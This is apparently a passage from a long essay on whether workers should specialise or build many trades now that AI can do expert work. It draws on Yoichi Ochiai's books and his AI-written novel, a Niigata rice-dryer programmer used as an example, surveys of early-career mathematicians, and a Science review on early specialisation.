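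She wants them to have "living knowledge", which a person can use freely in new situations. Children get it by guessing what a word means, using it, and correcting the guess. One two-year-old said *hairu* ("go in") both when getting into the bath and when getting out, apparently thinking that it meant stepping over the edge. Another child took "left" to mean wherever one wasn't looking, and searched for things "on the left" under the sofa. Children have to use a word many times and notice when it fails, because a definition can't teach them the right meaning.

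Ochiai's method has only one moment of that kind, when the designer looks the passage up again and finds that she had it half wrong. Until then, a mistaken hook can go uncorrected for years. Imai also warns the ministry that careless use of AI may encourage children to look for easy answers without connecting words to experience. Ochiai would probably agree with this, given his emphasis on the body and the senses.

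Much of the remaining difference depends on who is learning. The library lists *忘れる読書* for general readers, who mostly already have a working stock of words and ideas, while Imai worries about children who are still building theirs. The engineer with the ceramics book is somewhere in between. After years of work with materials, the engineer can easily follow the chapter on firing temperatures and safely forget it. But "leather-hard", the potter's term for clay that is firm enough to carve but still damp, won't mean much until the engineer has cut into some clay too early and some too late.

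## How far to specialise when AI can do expert work

The engineer who has learned when clay is ready to carve has tacit knowledge, which is know-how that a person can't fully put into words. Ochiai's early career advice relied on such knowledge. A skill that you can't write down is hard for a rival to copy, and in 2016 it seemed hard for a computer to copy too. Ten years later he had an AI model write a whole novel in his style, though he had never written down rules for that style.

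### A problem of one's own

In March 2016 Shogakukan published Ochiai's *これからの世界をつくる仲間たちへ* ("To the friends who will make the world to come"), a book for young people. By readers' accounts, which are also the source of the questions below, he tells them to find a problem of their own, go deep into it, and build up tacit knowledge that others can't easily copy. He offers five questions for testing whether a problem is worth pursuing. Roughly, they are:

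1. Who will be happier if you solve it?
2. Why now, and why did nobody manage it before?
3. What earlier work does your idea build on?
4. Where could you go to do it?
5. Are the skills it takes hard for other people to reach?

Four of the five are about the problem, and only the last is about the person's skills. So he seems to recommend depth in a problem rather than in a profession. Thousands of people share a profession and learned it from much the same textbooks.

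Suppose a woman of thirty-five writes the control software for grain dryers at a small firm in Niigata. Farmers there might harvest rice at 23% moisture and dry it to 15% so that it keeps. If it dries too fast, the grains crack, and cracked rice sells for less. A common rule of thumb allows 0.8 percentage points an hour, so a load takes about ten hours. Ten years ago, her expertise was writing the code that held the dryer to that rate, but an AI model can now write that code in minutes.

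If she takes cracked rice as her problem, most of the questions are easy to answer. Solving it would make farmers happier, and it matters now because hot summers make grain more likely to crack. She can build on researchers' measurements of how rice dries, and she already lives among the dryers. She gets stuck on the fifth question, because programming used to be her answer. But she also knows which farmers overfill the machine, whose fields ripen unevenly, and how a good batch feels when she runs a hand through it, and nobody has written any of that down. She should probably spend the hours that AI saves her in other people's barns.

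### A hundred trades

In *日本再興戦略* ("A strategy for reviving Japan", Gentosha, January 2018), Ochiai, again by readers' accounts, praises the *hyakushō*, an old word for a peasant. The characters mean "a hundred surnames", and he takes the word to describe a person with a hundred trades, who still has others if a machine takes over one. This reading has some historical basis, as Yoshihiko Amino, a historian of medieval Japan, argued that many *hyakushō* were not mainly farmers and that one such family on the Noto peninsula ran trading ships.

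Later in 2018, Ochiai adapted the book's theme for companies in a talk at a Fujitsu event. He said Japan had used mass media and schooling to make people uniform because that was an efficient way to run a country with a growing population. Now that the population is shrinking and the gap between city and countryside is widening, he argued, a business that works in one will work less and less well in the other. His argument was about companies, but it also applies to the *hyakushō*. A village that has lost half its people can't keep both an electrician and a bookkeeper busy, but it may have enough work for one person who does both jobs.

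The advice to "go deep" and the advice to "have many trades" are compatible if the trades all serve the same problem. To stop rice cracking, the programmer needs to learn something about moisture sensors, a little agronomy, how to repair a burner and how buyers grade a sample. She would be a generalist, someone who works across several fields, but also a specialist in cracked rice. Ochiai's own career is similar, since his art and his company both grew out of work on light and sound. In *Digital Nature*, from the same year as the Japan book, he still wants people to have expert work, but more than one kind. He seems to have changed his emphasis more than his mind. The earlier book was for young people, most of whom don't yet have a first trade to add to. All this is inference.

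Knowing several trades protects a worker more if machines are unlikely to replace them all at once. Suppose each of three trades has a 30% chance of being lost to machines within ten years. If the risks were independent, the chance of losing all three would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%. But a single AI model can write code, keep accounts and translate manuals, so those three trades would probably be lost together, and the chance of losing all three is close to 30%. For a programmer, repairing burners is therefore a better second trade than bookkeeping, even if bookkeeping would be quicker to learn.

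### A model trained on one man

Ochiai's first novel, *すべては計算でできている* ("Everything is made of computation"), came out on 18 September 2026. In it, a 29-year-old systems engineer talks with an AI about unfairness at work, marriage, his parents and the death of someone he cares about. Ochiai told Real Sound that he wrote none of the novel. He did not write the afterword either, and he followed a rule never to edit the text or tell the AI to fix a particular passage.

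He first arranged tools and repeated steps around an existing language model, but the narration was flat and nothing in it felt new. This bothered him because he thinks a novel, like music or a haiku, can advance an argument through the feel of the words alone. So from February he also trained the model on his own text, and around July it suddenly improved.

He estimates that the 350 million characters of training text would fill about 4,000 paperbacks. The text included about 20 million characters from posts on X, 25 million from his blog and 30 million from transcribed interviews and conversations. The private material was the hardest to collect: files from the Mac he had as a student, old diaries from the social network mixi, emails and messages.

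He also has about 250 research papers, but he found that they add no individuality, however many are included in the training data, because they follow a set form. He says that published books alone aren't enough either and produce something like a parody, though people often suppose that a few dozen would teach an AI to write like their author. The likely reason, which he doesn't spell out, is that the author and then an editor smooth a book for strangers, and a model trained on the result picks up the favourite phrases and overuses them. In a message to a friend or an unplanned answer in conversation, a person reacts to something particular, and the model can learn how that person reacts.

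Ochiai says the writing improved at once when he added private and spoken text. But this was not a controlled test, because he changed the amount of text as well as the kind. By his own conversion, thirty books would be less than 1% of the final total. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train one model on a million characters of books and another on a million characters of messages, then ask readers who know him to compare the results.

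The novel casts doubt on the advice of 2016. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea of tacit knowledge famous, wrote that we can know more than we can tell. This unspoken knowledge protected experts from older software, which needed somebody to write out the rules. A language model learns from examples, so what an expert can't explain may not matter if the expert has left enough examples behind. Ochiai's diaries provided such examples, and his style was safe from imitators mainly because nobody else had them.

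Something similar has happened in customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant trained on past conversations. The agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. Novices gained far more, and the most experienced agents hardly gained. The researchers think the assistant passed on the best agents' habits, which those agents had presumably never written down. The programmer in Niigata should therefore care who keeps the records of her work. If her firm tapes her visits to the barns and logs every adjustment she makes, next year's software could include what she knows about overfilled dryers.

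Ochiai's remark that individuality needs a life with some flavour, which Real Sound put in its headline, follows fairly naturally from how the model was trained. Someone who had written only papers and reports, however good, would have given it nothing to work with. The remark is less reliable as career advice. Readers will buy a novel because it sounds like Ochiai, but few farmers will pay extra for a dryer because its programmer has led an interesting life, though they might stay with her firm because they know her.

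The way he made the book supports his older advice better than the headline does. He wrote none of its sentences, but he had to know how to train a model, recognise lifeless prose, and have a saved record of fifteen or twenty years of his own chatter. Very few people have all three, and he used them on a problem he had chosen.

### The mathematicians

Tanabe concluded from the forecasts of 2018 that by 2030 people without specialist knowledge would be unable to find work. This assumes that specialist knowledge will stay scarce, and mathematicians, whose work is highly specialised, have just found out that it may not. In February 2026 Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, still thought that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no language model come up with a genuinely new idea. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted him and didn't disagree, but warned that the state of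 the art could change quickly. In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, in about six weeks. A month earlier, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) ("Young mathematicians lose heart"), Terence Tao had predicted a proof around 2050.

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between September 17 and October 8 for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. Asked how their probability of staying in academic mathematics had changed over the last couple of months, 69.9% said it had gone down. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expect more trouble getting an academic post. DeepTech reports that more than half of those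 who use AI in their research don't enjoy it, yet about 17% of all respondents pay $200 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription. Many are afraid of falling behind colleagues who use it.

The written answers are more informative about specialising than the percentages. One respondent dropped at least two projects because an AI might solve a well-known problem after someone had spent two months on it. Another had repeatedly been given AI-generated proofs to check by professors, which felt like being demoted from collaborator to "machine checker". A third, whose research is mostly programming, called AI "far better than me at this" and said it had made the coding dozens or hundreds of times more efficient, but found the loss of control depressing.

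Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. It spread through department mailing lists and group chats, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. It also measures only what people expect, and nobody yet knows how many will leave. But nearly all the answers came in before October 6, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems, and all of them came in before the Riemann proof, so the mood is unlikely to have improved since.

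Mathematics is also an extreme case. Its great problems are public, nearly all its knowledge is in print, and a computer can check whether an answer is right. Cracked rice in Niigata has these features to a much lesser degree, if at all. So the survey is strong evidence against specialising in problems that everybody can see, but weaker evidence against specialising in the kind that Ochiai told young people to look for in 2016. One respondent came to the same view as Ochiai independently, and now hesitates to work on anything except self-invented problems that aren't in the literature. But this person still fears that someone will give one of these problems to an AI, and has stopped sharing unfinished work, which used to be a pleasure.

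Some respondents are turning to breadth instead. An applied mathematician is comfortable betting that AI won't replace people who understand several fields and can combine them in new ways. That bet may be too confident, because language models are trained on text from more fields than any person has read. Someone who knows a bit of everything could be easier to replace than someone who knows one thing very well. Breadth is safer when it comes with things a model can't get from text, such as the farmers' trust or permission to open up the dryer.

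The best case for depth comes from the same university department as the survey. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that mathematicians will still have to decide which questions matter and help other people understand the answers. They want departments to hire based on talks, discussion and oral examination, instead of treating papers as decisive. A candidate who had let AI do all the thinking would do badly in such an interview. They concede that AI may eventually become better at choosing questions too. Some of their other reasons for expecting jobs to survive, such as endowments restricted to mathematics and universities' slowness to change, have little to do with depth and wouldn't help a programmer.

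Depth may also be harder to acquire now. One respondent sometimes asks AI to explain an argument instead of working through it, and finds that each time makes the next argument harder to work through. Another regularly gets suggestions from AI but has missed obvious ideas that weren't among them, because it is hard to look for more ideas when you have already been given several.

### Whether to specialise early

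Parents who read Ochiai must answer a version of this question before the job market settles, such as whether a child who loves the violin should give up everything else for it. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, a review in *Science* by Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), brought together 19 datasets on 34,839 top performers, including Olympic athletes, Nobel laureates, chess players and composers. Early stars and adult stars were mostly different people. For example, the world's ten best chess players under 14 and the ten best adults were nearly 90% different individuals over time.

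The review then compared the very best adults with those just below them. The very best had done less early practice in their own discipline and more in others, and had progressed more slowly at first. In science, the gap in practice outside the discipline was 0.58 standard deviations, so a typical Nobel laureate had practised more outside the discipline than roughly 72% of the winners of lesser prizes. The gap was 0.51 in sport and 0.39 in music. World-class athletes had on average played two other sports over nine years of childhood and youth.

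Güllich and colleagues suggest that people who try several disciplines are more likely to find the one that suits them, learn how to learn, and run less risk of burning out or getting stuck in something they no longer enjoy. Learning how to learn fits Ochiai's emphasis on being willing to start again as a beginner. But the review doesn't cover AI, and its evidence is correlational, so it can't show that practising other disciplines made anyone better at their main one.

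Looking only at people who succeeded can also mislead. A slow starter gets into the data only by becoming extremely good later, whereas a child prodigy may get in with the help of early coaching and a place in a good squad. Among those who made it, a slow start will look like an advantage even if it was a handicap. The review rejects two related explanations, but its arguments don't rule this one out. Early success does help, in that athletes who reach an international junior championship are 49 times as likely as everyone else in their sport to reach a senior one.

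The finding about adults who are good but not world-class is more useful to most of Ochiai's readers. Those who practised their own discipline more did better, while practice in other disciplines made a negligible difference. That favours specialising, at least for being good at one fixed skill. But the programmer can't learn from it what to do when the work itself changes, because the chess players and violinists in these studies spent their whole careers on the same game or instrument.

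She does have to decide how to train the person who will take over from her. Brooke Macnamara, one of the review's four authors, has suggested to Purdue University that trainee surgeons might practise partly with AI tools and partly without. A trainee in Niigata could do the same with rice by judging a few loads by hand each week and writing down a drying time before looking at the AI's recommendation.
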